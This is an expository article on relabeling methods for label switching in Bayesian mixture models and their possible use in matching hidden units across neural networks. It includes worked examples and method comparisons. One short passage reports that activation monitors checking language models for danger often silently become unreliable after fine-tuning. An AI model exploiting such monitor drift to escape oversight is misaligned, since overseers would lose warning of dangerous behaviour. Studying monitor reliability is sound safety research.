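# Relabeling methods from Bayesian mixture models and the matching of hidden units across neural networks

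## Two problems of arbitrary numbering

Relabeling is a family of techniques in Bayesian statistics for numbering the parts of a mixture model consistently. A mixture model describes data as a blend of several simple distributions, called components. Their order is arbitrary, so component 2 in one fit may be component 1 in the next. Statisticians have published relabeling algorithms since the late 1990s. The units in a neural network's inner layers are also numbered arbitrarily, and researchers who work out what single units do would like to find the same unit in another network. Whether relabeling algorithms can help them depends on how similar the two problems are. Very small examples show most of the similarities and some of the differences.

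### Mixtures and label switching

In 1894 Karl Pearson analyzed measurements of 1,000 crabs, one number per crab: the ratio of forehead to body length. W. F. R. Weldon, who had given him the data, suspected that the sample contained two subspecies. Pearson modeled it as a sum of two bell curves, and Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, fitted the same kind of model again with modern tools. A two-component Gaussian mixture like this one gives a measurement $x$ the probability density

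$$p(x) = w_1\,N(x;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + w_2\,N(x;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and spread of component 1, and the weight $w_1$ is the share of crabs that come from it. Nobody observes which component a given crab belongs to. A mixture with $K$ components has $K$ such terms.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that reflects what seems plausible before the analyst sees the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data given the parameter values. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over parameter values given the data. For mixtures, the posterior is usually too complicated to work with directly, so analysts sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A program takes a long random walk through the parameter space,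 spending time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The positions along the walk are the draws, and averaging a quantity over them estimates its posterior mean.

Now exchange the two components, so that $(w_1,\mu_1,\sigma_1)$ and $(w_2,\mu_2,\sigma_2)$ trade places. The density is the same two terms added in the other order. Every crab is as probable as before, and the likelihood does not move. If the prior also treats the components alike, which is the natural choice for an analyst who has no information to tell them apart, the posterior does not move either. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, writes this for any number of components. With $\tau$ a permutation of the numbers 1 to $K$, $\theta$ the component parameters and $w$ the weights,

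$$L(\tau\theta,\tau w;x)=L(\theta,w;x) \ \text{ and } \ p(\tau\theta,\tau w)=p(\theta,w) \ \Rightarrow\ p(\tau\theta,\tau w\mid x)=p(\theta,w\mid x).$$

The $K$ components can be numbered in $K!$ ways, so a peak of the posterior with distinct components comes in $K!$ equally high copies: 2 for two components, 24 for four, and 720 for six.

The copies do their damage when someone takes averages. Because the posterior has the same height at $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ and $(\mu_2,\mu_1)$, the integral that defines the posterior mean of $\mu_1$ turns into the one for $\mu_2$ when the two variables trade names. The two means are therefore equal, whatever the data. Four invented draws make the point, for data with one cluster near 0 and another near 10:

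| Draw | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Average | 5.025 | 5.025 |

Each draw describes the data well, but averaging them puts both means at about 5, where there may be no data. This happens because draws 2 and 3 use the opposite numbering from draws 1 and 4, a change between draws that statisticians call label switching. Reversing the entries in draws 2 and 3 gives the averages the analyst wanted, 0.05 and 10.0. Relabeling means choosing such a permutation for every draw, and *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) still describes it as the standard response to the problem.

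The crab data show the same effect as the invented draws. Jasra and colleagues shuffled the labels in their MCMC output to bring the effect out, and got the same posterior mean for both components and a probability close to 1/2 that any given crab belonged to component 1. These summaries alone would suggest that there are no subspecies. Yet the plotted distribution of each mean has two separate peaks, one for each possible population, so the draws still distinguish the populations and only the averaging hides this.

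Many inferences do not depend on how the components are numbered. Stan's *Label switching in mixture models*, part of the guide to a widely used statistical program, notes that the probability of a new observation is the same under any numbering. An analyst who only wants predictions can therefore leave the labels alone, but the numbering becomes a problem for questions about a particular component.

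In practice, label switching often doesn't occur even when in theory it should. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 points from four well-separated bell curves and ran a Gibbs sampler, a common form of MCMC that updates one group of parameters at a time, for 150,000 iterations. It stayed in one of the 24 copies throughout. They count this as a failure despite the tidy output, because a sampler that cannot cross between copies may also miss solutions that differ in substance. *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (2018) is less concerned about missing copies, as long as the sampler explores the possible mixture distributions properly. An analyst who wants all the copies can apply a random permutation after each draw. Both positions rest on a distinction that matters even more for networks, between draws that differ only in how their components are numbered and draws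 that are different explanations of the data, which no permutation can turn into each other.

### The same symmetry in a layer of hidden units

A neural network with one hidden layer computes, in the notation of Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

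Each $j$ indexes a hidden unit, or neuron. The unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights $w_j$ (unrelated to the mixture weights above), adds a bias $b_j$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The result, called the unit's activation, is multiplied by the outgoing weights $a_j$ to give the unit's contribution to the output. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

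A network has one input and two ReLU units. Unit 1 has incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3. Unit 2 has incoming weight −1, bias 4 and outgoing weight −1. For the input 2, unit 1 has activation 2·2 − 1 = 3 and contributes 9, while unit 2 has activation −2 + 4 = 2 and contributes −2, so the output is 7. If the units swap places and each keeps all three of its numbers, the contributions are −2 and 9, and the output is still 7. The same holds for every other input, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. But if only the incoming weights and biases are swapped, the output for the input 2 is 3·2 − 1·3 = 3, so the network computes a different function.

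In a deeper network, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, and the same swap works in each layer. It also works in the MLP layers of language models, which contain their hidden units. Many current models give each of these units two sets of incoming weights instead of one, and both sets must be swapped along with the unit.

A layer of 128 units has 128! orderings, about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. If the units use the tanh function, each can also change sign, which raises the count to 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*). Trying every ordering is trivial for a six-component mixture, which has only 720, but infeasible for even this small layer.

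Wiese and colleagues draw the parallel with mixtures explicitly. A network with a prior on its weights has a posterior like any other statistical model, and for commonly used priors that posterior is unchanged when the units in a layer are reordered. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained networks with two hidden units on a simple classification problem, collected 10,000 sets of trained weights, and plotted the output weights against each other. Because of the symmetry, the main peak appears twice, as a mirror image. They also derive that the posterior distribution of a weight is the same for every unit in a layer, which is the counterpart of the coinciding means.

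Averaging causes the same problem here as in the crab example. The average of the two-unit network and its swapped copy has two identical units, each with incoming weight 0.5, bias 1.5 and outgoing weight 1. For the input 2, the averaged network outputs 5, while the original network and its swapped copy both output 7.

Most networks, however, are trained rather than sampled from a posterior. A training run starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed, and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the error. The units keep their numbers throughout the run. But the usual random start favors no position in the layer, so which unit learns which task depends arbitrarily on the seed, and unit 417 of one run is no more likely to correspond to unit 417 of another run than to that run's unit 3. The numbering therefore changes from one training run to the next, whereas in a mixture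 it can change within a single run of the sampler.

Two runs may also differ by more than numbering. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Different random starts produced six distinct networks, which fall into two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions, so reordering the units can't turn a member of one family into a member of the other. If this happens with two units, it would be rash to assume that two large networks differ only in numbering.

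### What a unit's number is worth

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's outputs by what its inner parts compute, and in 2026 several groups argued for studying single hidden units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that the units of language models can be described concisely, and published an atlas of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe, for example, unit 2760 in layer 28 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This unit pushes the output toward the word "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

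*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits, the sets of parts that jointly produce a behavior, down to individual units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses units to detect harmful text. These units generally perform better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

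All of these findings identify units by model, layer and number. If the same model is trained again from another seed, layer 28, unit 2760 is an unrelated unit. The description no longer applies, the circuit diagram includes the wrong units, and a warning triggered by that unit goes off for the wrong reasons or not at all. Someone has to find the old unit under its new number, if it exists, or redo the work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that researchers who identify a circuit in one model typically do not know whether it exists under a different seed. They cite a study in which the high-level mechanism remained stable across training checkpoints and model sizes while the neurons involved changed considerably. If that pattern is general, they argue, a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an implementation detail.

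Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, is a milder case. The units keep their numbers, so in Part 2 Shone and Dunlap compare each unit of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. However, a finding about the base model can still stop being true after fine-tuning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) covers small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of danger. Fine-tuning frequently made them unreliable, usually because the signal had shifted rather than vanished, and nobody could detect the failure without measuring again.

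The features of a sparse autoencoder, which many researchers prefer to hidden units, are also numbered arbitrarily. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few learned parts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that the usefulness of these features depends on whether they reappear when the autoencoder is trained again. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a description of a feature from one run may not transfer to other runs if the feature has no counterpart in them.

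### Three senses of unit identity

Asking whether a unit in one network "is" a unit in another can mean three different things, and the answer can be yes for one and no for another.

Identity of index concerns a single network. Suppose someone copies the network, shuffles the units of a layer together with all their weights, and hides the shuffle. Each unit in the copy corresponds to exactly one unit in the original, and the task is to recover the permutation. In the two-unit example, the unit with the numbers 2, −1 and 3 is number 1 in the original and number 2 in the copy. Few people need to do this in practice, but the right answer is known, so the problem makes a good test.

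Identity of parameters concerns different solutions, typically from training with two seeds. Suppose a second network has a unit with the numbers 2.1, −0.9 and 2.9. We would naturally pair it with the unit above, although no shuffle turns one network into the other. Units can be paired by comparing their weights or their activations on the same inputs. Similarity is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how similar two units must be to count as a match, and some units may have no match.

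Two units have the same function if switching them off, or overwriting their activations, changes the network's behavior in the same way. Units with similar activations may still have different functions, because later layers may use their outputs differently. Different units within a single model can also have the same function, as an experiment in Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. For each question, he picked 12 units and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone, which often shifted the preferred answer from the final one (Paris) to the intermediate one (France). He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group shifted the answer, two subsets with no unit in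 common each shifted it on their own, so neither was the only circuit for the intermediate answer. Yavuz based this result on the models' scores for the two answers and did not check the disjoint subsets by generating text.

A finding can carry over from one network to another without pairing their units. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models implement the same algorithm by comparing their activations as a whole. On a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, they found that Pythia models across a wide range of sizes were alike, so an explanation of a small model could also apply to a large one. This result concerns the function of the whole mechanism and doesn't establish which units correspond.

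Statisticians designed relabeling for draws from one posterior, where the data and the number of components stay the same and a permutation accounts for most of the difference between draws. A shuffled copy of a network fits that description perfectly, so for identity of index, transfer depends on whether the algorithms can find the right permutation among 10²¹⁵ or more. For identity of parameters, transfer depends on whether separately trained networks contain largely the same units, since a relabeling algorithm returns a permutation even when no correct one exists. For identity of function, it depends on whether a close match in weights or activations predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the matched units.

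## How relabeling works in mixture models

Relabeling methods all choose a permutation for each of $m$ posterior draws, and they differ mainly in which part of a draw they compare. Some compare the component parameters. Others compare classification probabilities, the chances that observation $i$ came from component $k$ if the draw's parameters are right:

$$p_{ik}=\frac{w_k f(x_i\mid\theta_k)}{w_1 f(x_i\mid\theta_1)+\dots+w_K f(x_i\mid\theta_K)}.$$

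Here $f(x_i\mid\theta_k)$ is the density of component $k$ at observation $i$. Many samplers also draw an allocation $z_i$ for each observation, which is the index of the component it belongs to in that draw. Allocations carry less information than probabilities, but they use less memory and are easier to compare.

### Ordering constraints

The simplest remedy is to sort the components of every draw by one parameter, usually the mean, and renumber them so that $\mu_1<\mu_2<\dots<\mu_K$. This needs no reference for comparison and no updates. Sorting 10,000 draws took a tenth of a second in tests by Papastamoulis.

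Sorting works for the invented draws with means near 0 and 10 because the two means never come close. Suppose instead that a narrow component has mean 20 in each of four draws, and a wide component has means 22, 19, 21 and 18. Both average 20. Sorting labels the smaller mean in each draw "component 1", so that component gets 20, 19, 20 and 18 and averages 19.25, while "component 2" averages 20.75. Each label now mixes draws from the narrow and wide components, and the gap between their averages comes entirely from the sorting.

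Jasra and colleagues had this problem with the speeds of 82 galaxies, a standard test case for mixture methods. They fitted six components and sorted the means, but the distributions of the second and fifth means still had more than one peak, which suggested that the copies of the posterior were still mixed together.

When each observation has several measurements, there may be no obvious parameter to sort by. In *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2017) simulated four groups centered on the corners of a square. Sorting by the horizontal coordinate leaves the two left-hand groups tied and the two right-hand groups tied, and sorting by the vertical coordinate creates the same problem. Sorting along a slanted axis would separate these four groups, but Jasra and colleagues call finding a suitable constraint almost impossible for multivariate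 problems in general.

They also point out that sorting changes the model. It has the same effect as multiplying the prior by $K!$ where the constraint holds and setting it to zero elsewhere. By sorting, an analyst who chose a symmetric prior to express ignorance about the components adds an opinion about them. In his thesis, *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Normal Distributions*, Stephens (1997) proposed a more flexible approach, in which the interpretation of the groups is "discovered rather than imposed."

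### Stephens's algorithm

*Dealing with label switching in mixture models* (Stephens, 2000) presents the algorithm that later work usually takes as its benchmark. The algorithm takes a table of classification probabilities for each of the $m$ draws, with $n$ rows for the observations and $K$ columns for the components. Renumbering the components reorders the columns. The algorithm aims to order the columns of each table so that all $m$ tables agree as closely as possible with a single average table.

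Let $\tau_t(k)$ be the component of draw $t$ that receives the new number $k$. The algorithm starts from a set of permutations, usually those that leave the numbering unchanged, and alternates between two steps.

1. Average the reordered tables: $q_{ik}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} p^{(t)}_{i\,\tau_t(k)}$.
2. For each draw, choose the permutation $\tau_t$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p^{(t)}_{i\,\tau_t(k)}\,\log\frac{p^{(t)}_{i\,\tau_t(k)}}{q_{ik}}.$$

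The quantity in step 2 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when the two tables are identical. The algorithm stops when the total divergence over all draws no longer falls.

In an example with three observations and two components, the current average probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for component 1, and therefore 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for component 2. A new draw has component-1 probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. Without relabeling, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the draw from the average for the first observation is 0.2 log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36 with natural logarithms. The other two observations add 1.15 and 1.76, for a total of 4.27. Swapping the components changes the draw's component-1 probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which reduces the total to 0.08. The algorithm therefore swaps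 the components and uses the swapped draw in the next average.

Neither step can raise the total, because the average is the best table for the current permutations, and step 2 then finds the best permutations for that average. The process can still stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Jasra and colleagues advise running it from several widely spread starting points. When they applied it to the crab data, the permutations it found happened to put the smaller mean first in every draw. The classification probabilities, all near 1/2 before relabeling, then separated the two groups of crabs much more clearly.

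The main practical drawback is memory. With 10,000 draws, 256 observations and five components, the algorithm has to store 12.8 million probabilities. Another version processes draws as they arrive, for cases where this is too much.

Even a successful relabeling may not produce the groups an analyst hoped for. Jasra and colleagues also fitted two components to the heights of 454 plants of two types, whose histogram shows little sign of two groups. After relabeling, one component had a weight of 0.80, and the means were 13.75 and 13.90. C. R. Rao, who first analyzed the plants in 1948, had estimated one type's share at 0.566. Jasra and colleagues had slightly perturbed the data, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They still count the relabeling as a success because it isolated one of the two copies of the posterior. They think it showed that a single component explains the data well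 enough.

### The assignment problem

Step 2 seems to require trying all $K!$ permutations for every draw, but there is a shortcut. The cost of a permutation is a sum with one term for each pairing of a component in the draw with a component in the average. In the example above, the four possible pairings cost:

| | Component 1 of the average | Component 2 of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 of the draw | 1.47 | 0.07 |
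| Component 2 of the draw | 0.01 | 2.80 |

Keeping the numbering gives a total of 1.47 + 2.80 = 4.27, and swapping gives 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08. With more components, the table has $K$ rows and $K$ columns, and the task is to choose one entry from each row and column so that the sum is as small as possible. This is the assignment problem, which also arises when a manager assigns $K$ jobs to $K$ workers at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly in a number of steps that grows as $K^3$. For nine components, the program fills in 81 entries instead of checking 362,880 permutations. The same algorithm makes it feasible to match hidden units one-to-one in layers with hundreds of units.

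This method works only if the total cost is a sum of costs for separate pairs. If the cost of pairing two components depended on how the others were paired, a table with one cost for each pair could not represent it.

### Matching every draw to a pivot

Pivotal reordering, which Marin, Mengersen and Robert published in 2005, does without the repeated averaging. The analyst chooses one good draw as the pivot, usually the one with the highest posterior probability. Every other draw receives the permutation that brings its parameters closest to the pivot's. If each component has $J$ parameters, and $\xi_{kj}$ is parameter $j$ of component $k$, this means maximizing

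$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\xi^{(t)}_{\tau(k)\,j}\;\xi^{*}_{kj},$$

where the star marks the pivot. Maximizing this sum is equivalent to minimizing the Euclidean distance, because renumbering a draw does not change its length as a vector. One pass through the draws is enough. The software by Papastamoulis tries all $K!$ permutations here, although the objective is a sum over pairs and an assignment solver would give the same answer.

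Relabeling by comparing parameters can distort estimates when a component is empty, meaning that a draw assigns no observations to it. The sampler then draws that component's parameters from the prior. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos demonstrated the problem in *An artificial allocations based solution to the label switching problem* (2010) by simulating 160 observations from three components with means −20, 20 and 21. One component was empty in almost 17% of the draws, and its mean could then fall almost anywhere between −110 and 151. Pivotal reordering treated a very high value as the component with the highest mean and a very low one as the component with the lowest. As a result, it estimated the two upper means as 23.08 and 17.62.

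Their own method, equivalence classes representatives (ECR), gave 20.46 and 19.61. It compares allocations, not parameters. Two allocation vectors are equivalent if renumbering the components turns one into the other, so (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) are equivalent because both put the first two observations in one component and the third in another. ECR takes a pivot allocation $z^*$ and permutes the labels in each draw so that as many observations as possible have the same label as in $z^*$.

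For example, let the pivot be (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3) and the draw (2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 1). They agree on only the fifth observation. Changing 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 1 to 3 turns the draw into (1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3), which agrees with the pivot on five of six. To find this permutation, a program counts how many observations each component of the draw shares with each component of the pivot, then solves the assignment problem on the counts.

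The pivot matters because choosing an arbitrary representative from each equivalence class does not remove the duplicate copies from the posterior. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos showed this with a two-component mixture fitted to five counts. Choosing representatives at random left a sizeable remnant of the second copy, which disappeared when they chose the ones most similar to the allocation (1, 2, 2, 1, 1). The exact pivot matters less, since several plausible choices gave almost identical results.

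The galaxy data show how far the methods can disagree. The table gives the estimated means of the six components, in thousands of kilometers per second. The figures for sorting and Stephens's algorithm come from Jasra and colleagues, and the other two columns come from a separate run of the same model by Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos.

| Component | Sorting | Pivotal reordering | Stephens's algorithm | ECR |
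|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 | 7.92 | 9.71 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 16.46 | 16.35 | 19.01 | 18.29 |
| 3 | 19.90 | 19.86 | 19.88 | 19.88 |
| 4 | 22.21 | 22.21 | 22.71 | 22.75 |
| 5 | 25.62 | 25.53 | 22.86 | 23.00 |
| 6 | 34.84 | 34.60 | 32.92 | 32.84 |

Pivotal reordering nearly reproduces the sorted means. More than 30% of the draws had at least one empty component, which pushed the extreme means outward. Stephens's algorithm and ECR agree closely, but both compare how the observations divide among the components, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Relabeling took an average of 1.56 seconds with ECR and 256.68 seconds with Stephens's algorithm.

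*Label Switching in Bayesian Mixture Models* (Rodriguez and Walker, 2014) compares relabeling strategies and adds two versions of ECR that update the pivot. The first resets each observation's entry in the pivot to its most common label among the relabeled draws, relabels the draws to match the new pivot, and repeats until their agreement stops improving. It needs only the allocations, but it can settle on a poor pivot. The second takes the pivot from the classification probabilities, so it resembles Stephens's algorithm and has the same memory requirement.

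Any method with a pivot must handle draws that correspond to different explanations of the data. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos fitted three heavy-tailed components to the galaxy data and relabeled the draws with ECR. The first mean stayed near 9.7, but the second alternated between about 20 and 33, and the third between about 22.6 and 21.3. They then clustered the relabeled draws and found two explanations, with 83% and 17% of the posterior weight. Relabeling made the second explanation visible here, but averaging over all the relabeled draws would have hidden it again, because a second mean between 20 and 33 fits neither explanation.

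### Clustering the components or the observations

The k-means algorithm sorts points into a fixed number of clusters by alternately assigning each point to the nearest center and recomputing the centers. Stephens's algorithm has the same form, with the average table as the center. Gilles Celeux's 1998 method applies the idea to whole parameter vectors. It gives each new draw the permutation that brings it nearest to a running average of the draws relabeled so far.

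Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter's version pools the components from all the draws and clusters them individually. For the four invented draws with means near 0 and 10, the pool contains eight means, and k-means splits them into four near 0 and four near 10. Each draw has one mean in each cluster, so the cluster labels give its permutation. The method only has to cluster $mK$ points, without searching over permutations. If two components of a draw land in the same cluster, its labels don't form a permutation and the analyst has to set that draw aside. When this happens often, the components overlap or the model has too many of them.

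In *Bayesian Solutions to the Label Switching Problem* (2009), Puolamäki and Kaski pooled the components in a similar way but described each by a row of ones and zeros marking which observations it contained. They clustered the rows with a second mixture model. One version allowed two components of a draw to join the same cluster, and the other required one-to-one matching. They tested both on 100 small data sets with five observations from each of three bell curves. When the curves were centered at −2, 0 and 2, the two versions were about equally accurate. When the centers were only 2/3 apart, the unrestricted version gave the correct group an average probability of 0.442, against 0.382 for the one-to-one version and 0.380 for Stephens's algorithm. Guessing would give 0.333. They attribute the gap to the many draws in which one component was empty, leaving fewer than three groups to match.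 The test is small, with 15 observations per data set, but it shows that requiring one-to-one matching can make the result worse.

Data-based relabeling, the main proposal of Rodriguez and Walker, starts from the fact that observations allocated together should remain similar whatever number their component has. It first uses the data and the allocations to estimate a center $m_k$ and a spread $s_k$ for each cluster. Then it gives each draw the permutation that puts the observations closest to the centers. With one measurement per observation, it minimizes

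$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i\,:\,\text{new label of } i\,=\,k}\left(\frac{x_i-m_k}{s_k}\right)^2 .$$

The centers stay fixed, so relabeling each draw means solving one assignment problem. The method doesn't need classification probabilities or the component parameters.

Egidi and colleagues use $K$ observations, called pivots, to relabel each draw without optimizing anything for individual draws. They first calculate how often each pair of observations shares a component, which does not depend on the labels, and use these frequencies to divide the observations into $K$ groups. From each group they pick a pivot that is rarely or never in the same component as the other pivots. With $K = 3$, if the pivots have labels 3, 1 and 2 in some draw, then component 3 becomes 1, component 1 becomes 2, and component 2 becomes 3.

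This only works for draws in which every pivot has a different label, so the rest must be discarded. In two of the three simulated layouts, several rules for choosing pivots discarded less than 1% of the draws. In the third, where the groups were closer together, one rule discarded about 92%. The remaining draws approximate the posterior conditional on all $K$ groups containing observations, rather than the full posterior, and this approximation worsens as the discarded share grows.

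### Keeping the uncertainty

All the methods so far choose a single permutation per draw, even when another is nearly as good. In *Probabilistic relabelling strategies for the label switching problem in Bayesian mixture models*, Sperrin, Jaki and Wit (2009) instead treat the permutation as an unknown with a probability distribution. They use the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the missing data, here the permutations, and updating the parameters.

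The algorithm begins with rough estimates $\hat w$ and $\hat\theta$ of the component weights and parameters, for instance from sorting. For each draw and every permutation $\nu$ it calculates

$$g_t(\nu)\ \propto\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat w_{\nu(z_i)}\,f\big(x_i\mid\hat\theta_{\nu(z_i)}\big),$$

which is large if the draw's allocations make sense once component $k$ takes the number $\nu(k)$. It rescales these values so that they add up to 1. Then it updates the estimates by averaging every draw under every permutation, with these probabilities as weights. If a two-component draw has probability 0.9 of being correctly numbered, for example, it contributes $0.9\mu_1+0.1\mu_2$ to the new estimate of the first mean. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

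Sperrin and colleagues also propose treating uncertainty about the right permutation as a sign that the model has too many components. For the galaxy data, there was little or no doubt about the permutation with three or four components. With five, two permutations often had a reasonable probability, which suggests that two of the components are virtually indistinguishable.

Probabilistic relabeling requires a calculation for each of the $K!$ permutations. Solving an assignment problem doesn't avoid this, because it finds the best permutation but not the total weight of all the others. Puolamäki and Kaski, who also developed a probabilistic method, suggest an approximation that finds the best permutation with the Hungarian algorithm and then counts only the permutations a few swaps away from it. But in simulations by Egidi and colleagues, their method gave unreliable estimates of the group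 means and took over 200 seconds, compared with less than 3 for ECR.

### How the methods compare

Papastamoulis ran eight methods on the same draws. The table below covers two of his data sets: the lengths of 256 fish, fitted with five components, and 280 simulated points from nine components. The times include relabeling but not preparing the input. The last column gives the share of the simulated points assigned to the right group.

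| Method | What it compares | How it finds the permutation | Fish, 10,000 draws | Nine components, 15,000 draws | Correct, nine components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering constraint | One parameter | Sorting | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 83.6% |
| Pivotal reordering | All parameters | All $K!$ | 3.5 s | Not run | – |
| Stephens | Classification probabilities | Assignment | 56.9 s | 431.3 s | 92.9% |
| ECR | Allocations | Assignment | 3.4 s | 9.1 s | 92.9% |
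| ECR, first iterative version | Allocations | Assignment | 17.8 s | 58.1 s | 92.9% |
| ECR, second iterative version | Allocations and probabilities | Assignment | 13.4 s | 50.2 s | 92.9% |
| Data-based | Observations and allocations | Assignment | 11.4 s | 61.1 s | 92.9% |
| Probabilistic | Observations, allocations and parameters | All $K!$ | 613.7 s | Not run | – |

Papastamoulis left pivotal reordering and the probabilistic method out of the nine-component comparison because each would have needed 362,880 evaluations per draw. The five methods that solve an assignment problem were equally accurate, so on this evidence the sensible choice is the fastest of them, plain ECR.

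Methods that group the observations almost identically can still give different estimates of the components. In the fish data, any two of the eight methods assigned at least 99% of the observations to the same group. After relabeling with ECR or Stephens's algorithm, the posterior distribution of the highest mean, that of the fifth component, had a main peak at 12 and a minor one between 5 and 6. Pivotal reordering and the data-based method produced no minor peak, and their results resembled those of sorting.

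Sperrin and colleagues compared seven methods. All did well when the components were clearly different, but none was best in every case when two components overlapped heavily. To score each method, they built a mixture from its average parameters and measured the distance from the true distribution, so lower scores are better. For 50 observations from two equally large components centered at 0 and 2, sorting scored 205, Stephens's algorithm 166 and the best probabilistic method 83. For 100 observations from components centered at 0 and 0.1, Stephens's algorithm scored 0.4 and the probabilistic methods between 18 and 66.

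In the case with centers at 0 and 2, sorting gave the most accurate means, −0.02 and 1.90, but the worst overall score. Some draws fit the data with two components in the middle, one narrow and one wide, and every method overestimated the variances. When draws fit the data in such different ways, averaging them can give good estimates of individual parameters but a poor mixture.

### Summaries that need no labels

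Like predictions, some facts about groups do not depend on how the components are numbered. The most useful example is the probability $c_{ij}$ that observations $i$ and $j$ belong to the same component, which the analyst estimates as the share of draws in which they have the same label.

Suppose three draws allocate three observations to components as (1, 1, 2), (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2). Observations 1 and 2 are together in two of the three draws, so $c_{12}=2/3$. Similarly, $c_{13}=0$ and $c_{23}=1/3$. Computing these values does not require deciding whether component 1 of the first draw is the same as component 2 of the second.

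Analysts can also use these probabilities to choose a single grouping. Hurn, Justel and Robert used a loss that adds one point for every pair of observations that a grouping wrongly separates or joins. In the example, putting observations 1 and 2 together and leaving 3 alone has an expected loss of (1 − 2/3) + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. This is better than keeping all three apart, joining only 2 and 3, or joining everything, which have expected losses of 1, 4/3 and 2. For realistic data sets the number of possible groupings is enormous, so analysts have to search by trial and error with methods such as simulated annealing.

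Jasra and colleagues find this approach more satisfactory in principle than relabeling because it leaves the model unchanged. In practice, they use it when they want a single result, such as a clustering. They prefer relabeling when they need many quantities that depend on the labels, because this approach requires a new loss function and search for each one. Pair probabilities also show only which observations belong together, not the properties of a particular component, such as its mean or spread.

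### Sign flips and rotations in factor models

Researchers have since applied relabeling to Bayesian factor models, which explain many correlated measurements in terms of a few unobserved quantities called factors. The vector of measurements is $y=\Lambda f+\varepsilon$, where $f$ contains the factors and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each column of the loading matrix $\Lambda$ contains the effects of one factor on all the measurements.

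The factors in a factor model can be reordered, as mixture components can. A factor can also change sign together with its column of loadings, so five factors have $2^5\cdot 5!=3{,}840$ equivalent versions instead of 120. Tanh hidden units can change sign in a similar way. But factors can also be rotated. For any rotation matrix $R$, the loadings $\Lambda R$ with the factors $R^{\top}f$ predict the same measurements as $\Lambda$ with $f$, because $RR^{\top}$ is the identity. There are infinitely many rotations, so no program can list them all.

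MatchAlign and the rotation-sign-permutation method both start by rotating the loadings of each draw with varimax, a criterion that favors columns with a few large entries and many small ones. This generally leaves only the order and signs of the columns undetermined. MatchAlign then matches the columns of each draw to those of a pivot draw, allowing sign flips. The rotation-sign-permutation method matches them to a reference matrix, which it updates to the average of the relabeled draws, much as Stephens's algorithm updates its table.

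Suppose the reference has the columns (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and (0, 0.2, 0.7), and a draw has (0.1, −0.1, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.9, 0). Reversing the sign of the draw's first column gives (−0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which is close to the reference's second column. The draw's second column is already close to the reference's first. To minimize the total squared distance, we can choose the better sign separately for each possible pair of columns, then solve an assignment problem as before.

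A layer of ReLU units cannot be rotated freely in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and a rotation would generally change the output.

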